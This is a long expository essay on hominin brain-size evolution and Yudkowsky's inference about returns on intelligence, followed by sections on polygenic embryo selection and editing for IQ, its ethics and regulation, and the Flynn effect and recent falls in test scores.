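Gingerich's series has four phases when averaged over 100,000-year periods. Brain volume barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, barely changed again until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. He looked at records of climate, other animals and hominin behaviour but found no simple explanation for the turning points. The phases also depend on the length of the averaging period. The two phases of growth are indistinguishable from random change when the periods are 50,000 years long, and the two pauses are indistinguishable from it when they are 200,000 years long.

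This growth could have happened within species or mainly when new species replaced old ones. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to determine which happened, using 285 skulls. They split each skull's date into the average date for its species and the skull's difference from that average. If brains grew only when new species appeared, the species average should predict brain size, but the difference from it should not. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible family trees, dates and species labels.

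The result favoured the view that brains grew within species. After allowing for body mass, later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, but species with a later average date did not have detectably larger brains. Differences in brain size between species were associated with differences in body mass. Brain size also increased faster within more recent species, and fastest within Neanderthals.

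The body-mass data are a weak point in this analysis. For 184 of the 285 skulls there was no estimate of body mass, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range known for the species, narrowing the range by period and region where they had enough fossils. Because these random values don't depend on the individual's brain size, they would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species. If bodies grew larger over the time a species existed, some of the apparent growth in relative brain size might only be growth in body size. Püschel and colleagues got the same result with a different method of filling in the missing body masses, and the link is also weak within living primate species, so this explanation is less likely but not ruled out.

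Tattersall and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of new species. In eastern Africa they find no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, then a clear increase with *Homo heidelbergensis* about 600,000 years ago. Java is the main exception. Skulls there average 917 cm³ at Sangiran, more than a million years ago, and 1,148 cm³ at Ngandong, about 110,000 years ago. But Tattersall and colleagues think the Ngandong skulls may belong to a separate species, in which case much of this increase did not occur within a single species.

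The disagreement therefore depends largely on where researchers draw the boundaries between species. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), Du, Zipkin and colleagues found that change within lineages accounted for 64 per cent of the overall increase when they divided the fossils into many species, and 88 per cent when they used fewer. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the disappearance of smaller-brained hominins. Growth within lineages need not have been steady, and Du and colleagues concluded that short episodes of selection probably alternated with pauses or random drift, too quickly for the fossil record to show them separately.

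### Have brains shrunk since the ice age?

In the table, living people's brains are on average 11 per cent smaller than those of people in the Upper Palaeolithic. (Tattersall and colleagues give 12.7 per cent because they divide by the modern figure.) If the fall took 20,000 years, its rate was 6 darwins, about 16 times that of the long rise. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that language and symbolic thought allowed people to think better with less brain tissue. This is a conjecture, because fossils don't show how much tissue a way of thinking requires.

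Researchers disagree about whether brains shrank at all. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago. A year later Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no change over the past 30,000 years. They objected that only 23 of nearly 1,000 skulls came from the period of the supposed decrease. DeSilva's team replied that brains had shrunk, but treated the date and the cause as open. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, a 2025 paper that compares a mathematical model of brain evolution with the fossils, accepts that brains shrank recently, but the model produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, starting around 180,000 years ago.

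The make-up of the samples could explain part of the difference. Men's brains are on average roughly a tenth larger than women's, so the average brain size in an all-male fossil sample would be about 5 per cent larger than in a balanced modern sample, which is almost half of the apparent fall. People's bodies also became smaller after the ice age. Using ancient DNA, Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the genetic score for brain volume over the past 10,000 years, although such scores are imprecise. A modest decrease remains plausible, but its size and date are uncertain.

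### Brain volume and intelligence

A change in brain volume, in either direction, does not measure a change in intelligence. The largest meta-analysis of brain volume and IQ in living people, published by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2022, combined results for more than 26,000 people and estimated a correlation of 0.24, a little lower than the 0.3 that Yudkowsky used in 2013. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. Some of this modest link may come from causes, such as childhood nutrition, that affect both.

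A correlation of 0.24 implies that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 IQ points higher. Applying this to the 11 standard deviations of growth since *Australopithecus* would give about 40 points, the gap between an average person and someone who scores 140. Both people can learn a language, which no ape can do, so either changes in the brain's organisation mattered more than its volume, or the relationship among living people doesn't hold across species, or both.

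Brain volume also matches the archaeological record only loosely. Australopiths were probably making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago with brains barely larger than a chimpanzee's, and their brains didn't noticeably grow afterwards. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of similar size. But the larger brains of *Homo heidelbergensis* roughly coincide with the first throwing spears, tools with handles, and built shelters. Volume is some guide to what hominins could do, but a poor basis for calculating their intelligence.

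### Yudkowsky's inference from the record

Yudkowsky uses hominin evolution as evidence about the returns on improving intelligence. By his figures, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's over some five million years. (Averages from Tattersall and colleagues put the ratio at 3.3.) Some arguments against an intelligence explosion hold that each equal gain in ability requires several times as much computing power as the last. Yudkowsky argues that if hominin evolution had followed that rule, human intelligence might have required a brain a hundred times larger. He says it instead required about four times the volume and better algorithms for processing information.

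He thinks better algorithms account for most of the increase in intelligence. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been sufficient, evolution would have produced humans much sooner. The guppies support the premise about organ size, because their brains changed measurably in two generations.

He then uses the brain's energy consumption to argue that larger brains became more worthwhile as algorithms improved. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. But hominin brains grew, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient,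 people may buy so much more light that their total spending on lighting rises.

But brains could also have grown because energy became easier to obtain. Tattersall and colleagues report that most authorities regard stone tools, which gave access to better food, as a precondition for the later growth of the brain. If so, brains might have grown even while each additional cubic centimetre brought a smaller benefit than the last, and the timing of growth might be better evidence about diet than about the returns on intelligence.

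Yudkowsky acknowledges that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which could have stopped brains from growing however useful a larger one might have been. In that case, the modest fourfold increase wouldn't set an upper limit on the returns from brain size. He doubts that humans are right at the limit set by the birth canal, because some people have much larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history. That could be because larger brains had stopped adding much ability or because more ability had stopped adding many surviving children, and we can't tell which from skull size.

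The inference also assumes that brains grew because larger brains were useful. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for brain size. In the model, selection acts on ovarian follicles that mature late in development, and the brain grows because the two traits are genetically correlated. This correlation arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what appears to be cumulative culture. The model is a possible counterexample to the claim that brains must have grown because larger ones were useful, though fitting the fossils doesn't prove that evolution took this route.

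Yudkowsky also argues from the shape of the curve of hominin brain size against time. It looks straight or bends moderately upwards, whereas he would expect it to flatten if improvement had become steadily harder. The bend depends partly on the scale. The averages in the table rise by 200 cm³ per million years from *Australopithecus afarensis*, about 3.5 million years ago, to *Homo ergaster*, 1.6 million years ago. The rate is then about 400 up to the first *Homo heidelbergensis*, and nearly 480 from there to the people of the Upper Palaeolithic. In darwins, however, the three rates are 0.32, 0.40 and 0.35, which is roughly exponential growth with no clear acceleration.

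More detailed analyses do find acceleration on a proportional scale. Püschel and colleagues found it using logarithms, and *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) found that models with accelerating growth in relative brain size fitted the hominin fossils better than models without it. Yudkowsky suggests that selection for intelligence grew stronger, which would explain the acceleration even if the same amount of selection brought the same gain throughout.

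Yudkowsky thinks there is little room for stronger selection to have hidden diminishing returns, because a new mutation with a very small advantage usually dies out by chance. If later improvements had brought only tiny benefits, evolution would have largely stopped. This argument is weaker for a trait that depends on thousands of existing variants, each of which need only become slightly more common. It also concerns the benefit to survival and reproduction, which need not match the gain in ability. Yudkowsky concedes that being slightly cleverer could bring a large reproductive reward if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, but an AI system working on a technical problem would get no such reward.

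### Culture, numbers and feedback

Culture could have had a similar effect. A child who learns slightly better than others gains little if the adults know little, but much more if the adults can make spears, find water and treat wounds. The same small improvement in the brain therefore brings a larger advantage when there is more to learn. Hominin brains could have kept growing for this reason even if each improvement added less to individual ability than the one before.

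The achievements of modern humans are also poor evidence of what a single brain can do. Yudkowsky describes the objection that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they know. If language and accumulated knowledge explain most of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements, the gap came largely from crossing a threshold once, and a better brain might not bring another gain of that size. The dates support a large role for culture. *Homo sapiens* had appeared by about 230,000 years ago, but farming, writing and science all began within roughly the last 12,000 years, when brains did not grow and may have shrunk.

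Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees who could pass on everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra, so accumulation also depends on individual intelligence. He adds that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since they communicate slowly through speech and can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. The printing press had large effects on how people shared knowledge, even though it came long after speech and writing. He also considers the possibility that the first small ability to accumulate knowledge is worth more than all later refinements.

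It may be impossible to say how much of human success is due to brains and how much to culture, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. The gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore can't be used to measure the return on better brains alone. The evolutionary record is evidence against the view that every gain in ability needs exponentially more brain tissue, but it doesn't establish that returns were constant or rising.

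Culture and brain size may also have increased each other, which would make human evolution an early case of feedback. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated this process in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In their model, larger brains need more energy but hold more knowledge, which helps individuals survive. Individuals can work things out for themselves or learn from others. Where knowledge supports larger groups, there are more people to learn from, and a brain that can store what they know becomes worthwhile.

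Most simulated populations eventually settled at a stable brain size. The self-reinforcing take-off happened only under narrow conditions. Individuals had to copy one another accurately and already be fairly good at learning on their own, the environment had to reward additional knowledge, and reproduction couldn't be too concentrated in a few individuals. This would help explain why many animals learn from each other but only one lineage built up a large body of knowledge.

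The accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues report is consistent with such a loop, as they note. The long pauses fit less well, since brain volume in Gingerich's series barely changed between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, although hominins made stone tools throughout. Tattersall and colleagues also argue that growth was too irregular for a process driven by social life within the group. Because brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and Asia, they look for a cause common to all three. A feedback loop could still stall when food ran short or when copying errors destroyed knowledge as fast as people added to it, but we can't tell from the fossils whether that happened.

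Even if the loop operated, it increased the gain per generation without shortening the generations. Great apes and humans have similar generation times, with a median of about 25 years, and a longer childhood spent learning would tend to delay reproduction. But a useful technique can spread through a group in weeks, so culture could keep speeding up after brains had stopped growing.

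## Choosing embryos for predicted intelligence

Embryo selection works among the possible children of a single couple, unlike the selection in Iceland and Britain, which worked through differences in how many children people had. A clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory scores each one for a trait such as intelligence, and the parents choose which to transfer to the womb. This is both selection and deliberate enhancement, and companies in the United States already sell it.

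### The procedure and the expected gain

An IVF cycle begins with hormone injections that make many eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, and the laboratory fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for five or six days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, the part that would form the placenta, and freezes the embryo. The laboratory reads the DNA in those cells at many points in the genome, and a company uses the readings to calculate a polygenic score, as it would for an adult. The parents can transfer the highest-scoring embryo first and keep the others in case the transfer fails. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical cycle yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five.

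The gain is the expected IQ of the top-scoring embryo minus the average for all the couple's embryos. If a score predicts a share R² of the variation in IQ, the predicted IQs across a whole population have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. A couple's embryos differ less because they share the same two parents. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, half of the variance in the score lies between families and half among the children of one couple. The embryos' predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R² ÷ 2) points.

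The best of n random draws from a bell curve is on average i(n) standard deviations above the mean, where i(n) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. So

expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

For ten embryos and an R² of 5 per cent, this gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.6 IQ points. With an R² of 10 per cent, it gives about 5.2 points.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 10% | R² = 20% | R² = 50% |
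|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

The benefit of each extra embryo falls quickly. A couple choosing among 1,000 embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple choosing among ten. A more accurate score helps more, although R², the share of variance the score explains, has to quadruple for the gain to double.

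R² must measure how well the score predicts differences between siblings, since parents use it to choose among sibling embryos. Among unrelated people, a score can also reflect differences in ancestry and upbringing, but siblings share their ancestry and most of their upbringing. A company that uses the accuracy among unrelated people in the formula will therefore usually overstate the gain.

The table also assumes that the top embryo becomes a child, which often doesn't happen. Suppose each of ten embryos has an even chance of leading to a birth, whatever its score. The child then comes from the best of five viable embryos on average, and the expected gain falls from 3.6 points to 2.7 at an R² of 5 per cent, and from 5.2 to 3.8 at 10 per cent. If the chance is three in ten, the gains are 1.8 and 2.6 points.

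The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, built a fuller model from the records of two groups of IVF patients. It accounts for eggs that fail to develop, embryos with abnormal chromosomes, losses in freezing, failed implantations and miscarriages. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, the expected gain was 0.39 IQ points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Without these losses, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 points.

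### Why published estimates differ

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) puts the largest average gains from selection at 4.2 IQ points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. These figures match the last column of the table above, so they correspond to a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ. If the heritability of IQ is about 0.5, such a score would have to capture the effect of every relevant variant almost perfectly.

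Karavani and colleagues instead estimated what a couple could expect from a score built from the data available in 2019. Their score came from a genetic study of 234,569 people and predicted 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive test results among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random into 500 simulated couples, shuffled the DNA as sperm and egg formation would, and scored the resulting embryos. The highest-scoring of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average embryo, and the highest-scoring of five about 2.5 points above.

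Nearly all of the difference between 11.5 points and 3 comes from the accuracy of the score. The gain is proportional to the square root of R², so lowering R² from 50% to 4.3% divides the gain by about 3.4 and reduces Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points to 3.4. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Shulman and Bostrom calculated a ceiling for some future score, while the other paper describes the scores of its time. Even with their ceiling, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

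The average gain is a poor guide to any one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with ten embryos, parents of average IQ and a score that predicts 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. If the score and the parents' IQs together capture all the genetic influence, the selected child has an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent range from about 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

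Testing such predictions on real embryos would take decades, so Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families whose children had grown up. These families had height measurements but no IQ tests. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in seven families and below the family average in five. With about ten children per family, picking at random would have found the tallest in roughly three families. The score clearly helped, but it missed the tallest child in three-quarters of the families, and the score for height was far more accurate than the one for IQ.

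### Scores on the market in 2025 and 2026

The scores have improved since 2019. How much further they can improve depends on the share of the variation in IQ within families that common variants explain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, cites a large sibling study from 2022 that put this share at 14 per cent. At that level, choosing among ten embryos with even a perfect score based on common variants would gain about 6 IQ points. The essay points out that the same person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by about 8 points on average. That comparison is useful to a couple deciding whether to pay for embryo testing, but it may understate the gain's importance for a large group, because random test errors average out and a genetic gain would not.

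Herasight, an American company, has since reported a score close to that ceiling. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes tests on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank whose data were not used to build the score. Among unrelated people, the score predicted 16.4 per cent of the variation in a short reasoning test. Between siblings the relationship was about an eighth weaker, equivalent to predicting 12.6 per cent of the variation. At that level, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would give an average gain of 5.8 IQ points before any losses.

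Herasight then adjusted the result for measurement error in the test. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. No genetic score can predict that noise, so the raw figure understates how well the score predicts underlying ability. After adjusting for it and combining the British data with tests of American children aged nine and ten, R² rises to about 20 per cent, for a gain of 7.3 points. The same adjustment would raise the 14 per cent ceiling, so the two results are compatible. Psychologists often make this kind of correction, and it is reasonable here because parents want a more able child rather than a better test result, but 1.5 of the 7.3 points depend on it.

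*These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity. A rival, Nucleus Genomics, announced its own intelligence score in September 2026 and advertised a benefit of 14 IQ points. According to *AI Designer Babies?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected difference between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Couples choosing without the score would, on average, get an average embryo, and the white paper puts the gain over that at about 7 points from ten embryos and about 5 from five. These gains agree with the formula, given the R² of 19 per cent between siblings that Nucleus reports after adjusting for test error.

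Both companies' calculations are therefore right if their accuracy figures are, but outsiders can't fully check those figures. Herasight withholds the details of its score because it sells the product, although it reports that a score built from public data supports its broader conclusions. Both companies also rely heavily on UK Biobank siblings, who are mostly of European ancestry and older than the average Briton. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, by Lin, Procopio and colleagues at King's College London, studied cognitive scores in a different group of siblings. By Herasight's account, it found a sharper fall in accuracy within families than Herasight did. The gain falls in proportion to accuracy, so a score that lost half its predictive strength between siblings would deliver half the points.

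A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The claim is doubtful even on Nucleus's own figures. If its R² of 19 per cent is right and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With ten embryos, the one with the highest score would probably not be the smartest.

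Not every company that screens embryos sells intelligence scores. Orchid has offered scores for diseases such as schizophrenia, Alzheimer's and cancer. According to Turley (2021), MyOme appeared to be giving patients scores for cognitive ability, education and household income as part of a research protocol.

Professional bodies oppose using any of these products in clinics for now. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026), a literature review, found that other professional societies have issued similar warnings. *Foretelling the Future* (2025), another review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children. The first baby from polygenic screening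 was born in 2020, so nobody can yet compare the adult IQs of selected children and their unselected siblings.

Many countries permit embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. Selecting for traits is legal in the United States, so *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* and other work on regulation matter there mainly as proposals.

The effect on a population would be small unless IVF became far more common. Gwern doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use it. If a tenth of all babies gained 7 IQ points, the national average would rise by 0.7 points in a generation, or about 0.2 points a decade. That is similar in size to the decline of 0.30 points a decade that Kong and colleagues extrapolated for Iceland, but much smaller than the twentieth-century rise in test scores.

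Selecting embryos in one generation would also do little to increase the gain from selecting them in the next. The selected children would pass on their favourable variants, so their own children would have a higher average, but the next batch of embryos would vary no more than the last. A more intelligent generation might include geneticists who build better scores, but they would need about 30 years to grow up and train.

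### Many rounds of selection in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would remove that wait. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, and turn the cells into eggs and sperm. It would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. Only an embryo from the last batch would be implanted. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technology in its current form, in 2009.

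Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round of selection might take six months or less. Ten rounds would fit into five years, compared with 300 years for ten human generations. Their table gives upper limits on the gain of 65 IQ points for five rounds in which the laboratory picks the best of ten embryos, and 130 for ten rounds. A gain of 130 points is beyond what the IQ scale can measure, and means only that the embryo's genetic prediction would be far above that of anyone who has ever lived.

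The difficult step is making eggs and sperm. In 2016 a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi grew mouse eggs in culture from stem cells, bred healthy pups from some of them, and derived new stem cells from the resulting embryos. This completed the cycle from stem cell to egg to new stem cell in mice, although only a small fraction of the embryos became pups and the eggs needed support from ovarian tissue taken from mouse foetuses. This is much harder with human cells. Researchers have turned human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm, but by 2025 nobody had reported a mature human egg grown from stem cells.

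In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried another route, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. Some of these eggs could be fertilised, but the few embryos that grew for six days had abnormal chromosomes. An older forecast on the prediction website Metaculus put the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells in the 2030s.

Even without repeated rounds of selection, a reliable supply of lab-grown eggs would let a couple make 100 embryos instead of five. At an R² of 20 per cent, this would raise the gain from 5.5 to 11.9 IQ points. The laboratory would still have to biopsy and score every embryo, so the cost would rise in proportion to the number of embryos, while each additional embryo would add less to the gain.

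The gains would shrink over repeated rounds because selection uses up genetic variation, as it does in breeding, and inbreeding reduces it further. If a laboratory started with one couple and kept crossing brothers with sisters, inbreeding alone would halve the genetic variance among the embryos by the fifth round. Starting with many unrelated donors would preserve more variation, but the child would have little genetic connection to any one couple. Gwern notes that crossing the final embryos back with the parents' own cells would restore the connection but undo most of the gain.

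The score would also become less accurate. Each round of egg and sperm formation reshuffles the DNA, breaking some of the links between the score's markers and the variants that affect the trait. Selection also favours variants whose effects the original study overestimated, so the real gain falls short of the predicted gain, and the shortfall grows with each round.

Extrapolation creates an even larger uncertainty. Geneticists fitted the scores to living people, most of whom are within two or three standard deviations of the average. The assumption that small effects simply add up works well in that range, but nobody has tested it for an embryo with a score ten standard deviations above the average. Some combinations of genetic variants might damage health or prevent development altogether. A laboratory could detect an embryo that stopped growing, but it would have to wait years for some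 children to grow up before it knew whether they were intelligent or ill. That wait would bring back much of the delay that the procedure was supposed to remove.

### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only choose among variants the parents already carry, whereas gene editing could add others. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled the effects of changing many variants in an embryo at once, which they think might become technically possible within about 30 years. In their model, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

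Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, and their largest results are a poor guide to it. Cholesterol responds strongly in their model because a few rare protective variants have big effects and almost nobody carries two copies. Geneticists haven't found comparable variants that raise intelligence. Visscher and colleagues note that a typical variant changes a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. At that size, changing both copies at ten places in the genome would add at most 3 points, and changing them at 100 places would add at most 30.

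The total gain from editing grows in proportion to the number of edits, while the gain from selection grows more and more slowly with the number of embryos. For this reason alone, editing could raise intelligence more than selection does if it became cheap and accurate. Useful edits would still run out, starting with the variants of largest effect.

Editing also requires knowing which variants cause a trait, whereas choosing between siblings requires only markers that tend to be inherited with those variants. Changing such a marker would do nothing for the trait and might affect something else. Geneticists have identified few causal variants with certainty. In the model for coronary disease, misidentifying the two most important of the ten variants reduced the predicted benefit from a 32-fold drop in risk to less than a tenfold drop. Editing tools also sometimes cut the genome in the wrong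 place, and the chance of at least one harmful error rises with the number of edits.

Shai Carmi, the senior author of the 2019 embryo study, and two colleagues criticised the proposal in a commentary that *Nature* published alongside it. They called embryo editing against disease unsafe and unproven, and considered the predictions too optimistic. Visscher and colleagues list many of the same problems. The disagreement is mostly about how useful a calculation is when it assumes those problems are solved. The calculation is a poor estimate of what anyone could do with an embryo today, but it is more useful for showing that editing could have much larger effects than selection if the technical barriers were overcome. The case for discussing regulation early depends only on that possibility.

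### Side effects and fairness

Most genetic variants influence more than one trait, so parents who choose embryos for intelligence will also change other traits. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* warns that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are correlated with risks of anorexia and autism. Herasight found that American children with higher genetic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. This is reassuring about common childhood traits, but the children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of anorexia to have appeared. Most of the comparisons were also between unrelated children, whose family backgrounds differ.

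Parents could respond by scoring embryos for several traits and rejecting those with high risks, but the gain in each trait would be smaller. If they gave equal weight to four unrelated traits, each trait would gain half as much as if they selected for it alone.

The benefits would also be unequal. The scores come mainly from studies of people with European ancestry. In Herasight's American data, prediction was about a third weaker for African Americans and about two fifths weaker for East Asian Americans, although the second group was small. A 7-point gain would shrink to between 4 and 5 points for these groups. IVF is also expensive, and it is physically demanding for the woman. Visscher and colleagues calculated that genome editing would increase inequality in disease risk when few people used it, and reduce it only once more than half of the population had edited genomes. They suggest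 that governments could fund access and give priority to those at highest risk. This might work for a cheap procedure within one country, but it would do little for people in countries that can't afford it.

Critics also object that choosing children for intelligence revives eugenics, the movement that led to forced sterilisation in several countries and to mass murder in Nazi Germany. Visscher and colleagues answer that modern genetics should leave the decision to parents, with neutral counselling and no pressure from the state. John Harris and Julian Savulescu (a co-author of the editing paper) defend enhancement, but in *A not so new eugenics* the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that their moral theory conflicts with their support for free choice. If parents have a duty to produce the best possible children, it is hard to explain why the state should never enforce it. This objection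 applies only to arguments from duty, and a person could defend parents' freedom to choose without believing in any such duty.

Pressure can come from other parents as well. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) criticises companies for pushing parents to help their children compete from the start of life. If places at a university are fixed and every applicant gains 7 points, nobody's chance of getting in improves, but every family has paid for the test. Defenders of enhancement reply that intelligence also leads to discoveries and better decisions, which benefit everyone. Shulman and Bostrom make a version of this argument when they describe human ability as a major input to scientific progress. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size would depend on what the selected children went on to do.

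## Schooling, drugs and rising test scores: raising intelligence within a lifetime

Unlike embryo selection, food, schooling and medicine can also affect people who are already born. Over the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in most countries that kept track. This was the largest rise on record, and changes in food, schooling and medicine probably produced it, though nobody planned it. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s.

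New norms reset the average IQ score to 100, so researchers measure the rise in scores by giving the same people an old version of a test and a new one. People score higher on the old version. In 2014 Lisa Trahan and colleagues combined 285 such comparisons, covering about 14,000 people, and estimated a rise of 2.3 points per decade. For modern versions of the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler tests, the estimate was 2.9 points.

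*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) covers almost 4 million people from 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by an average of 2.8 points per decade, or about 30 points in all. The rate was 0.8 points per decade early in the 20th century, 7.2 in the 1920s, 2.1 between 1935 and 1947, and 3.0 from then until 1976, after which it slowed to 2.3. Trahan's team found no slowdown in its own data.

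### What raised the scores

A rise of 30 points in about four generations is far too fast for natural selection. A genetic change that doesn't involve selection could explain some of it: as people began to marry partners from further away, fewer children inherited two copies of the same harmful variant. Pietschnig and Voracek cite a calculation that this could have added no more than about 3 points in 50 years, so most of the rise must have come from the environment.

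Longer schooling could help explain the rise in test scores. Adults gained more than children on tests of reasoning and spatial skill, which is consistent with people staying at school longer over the century. But scores also rose among children too young for school, and the largest gains were on puzzles that schools don't teach. Better nutrition and health could explain the gains in infancy. They could also explain why gains slowed around the Second World War, although Pietschnig and Voracek didn't test this directly.

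Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added 4 or 5 IQ points in the United States after the 1970s. It can't explain the earlier rise, since exposure to lead was increasing for much of that time and probably held scores down. Television and computers came too late to explain the fast gains of the 1920s, and children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 with little access to either. Smaller families also seem an unlikely cause, because gains since 1960 were larger where birth rates were higher.

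Pietschnig and Voracek give most weight to a slower "life history", in which people who grow up in safer and healthier conditions mature later and invest more in developing their abilities. They did not measure this directly, but judged that it fits the pattern of gains better than the other theories do. Several of the other causes could have operated at the same time.

### Did general ability rise?

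People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to a general cognitive ability called g. If g had risen, we would expect the largest gains on the tests that measure it best.

Pietschnig and Voracek found gains of 4.1 points per decade in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but only 2.1 in crystallised intelligence, which covers vocabulary and other knowledge. They class crystallised tests as the better measure of g and conclude that g did not rise. The conclusion depends heavily on that ranking. Many psychologists regard matrix puzzles, a standard fluid test, as one of the best single measures of g, and on that view the same figures would suggest that g rose.

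Comparing individual subtests avoids these broad categories. *To g or Not to g?* compared subtest scores from 1,187 children aged 7 to 15, tested between 1957 and 1999, and found that the gains were not strictly proportional to how well each subtest measures g, which is some evidence against a uniform rise in g. But whether verbal or non-verbal scores had risen more depended on whether the researchers compared test versions or birth years, which shows how hard it is to separate a change in people from a change in tests.

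As scores rose, people probably became much better at the abstract classification and pattern-finding that the tests reward, with a smaller gain in overall ability. By today's norms, the average person in 1909 would have scored about 70, which is around the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. That score can't be taken at face value, because most adults of that time held jobs, raised families and followed the rules of complicated games.

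### Falling scores since the 1990s

Scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and a later synthesis that found declines in 13 countries, including some in Africa and the Americas. The Nordic countries have some of the best records because they test young men for military service. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply. Finnish scores rose until 1997 and then fell.

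Some researchers blamed the fall in scores on immigration, or on larger families among people with lower scores. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested these explanations by comparing Norwegian brothers. If scores fell only because less able parents were having more children, the mix of families would change from year to year, but brothers born in 1978 and 1985 should score about the same, apart from a small effect of birth order. Bratsberg and Rogeberg instead found that the rise, the turning point among men born in the mid-1970s, and the fall all appeared within families. The main cause of both trends must therefore be something that differed between brothers, such as schooling, media or health.

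Evidence from neighbouring Sweden also counts against the family-size explanation. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites evidence that Swedish men with higher conscription scores had more children.

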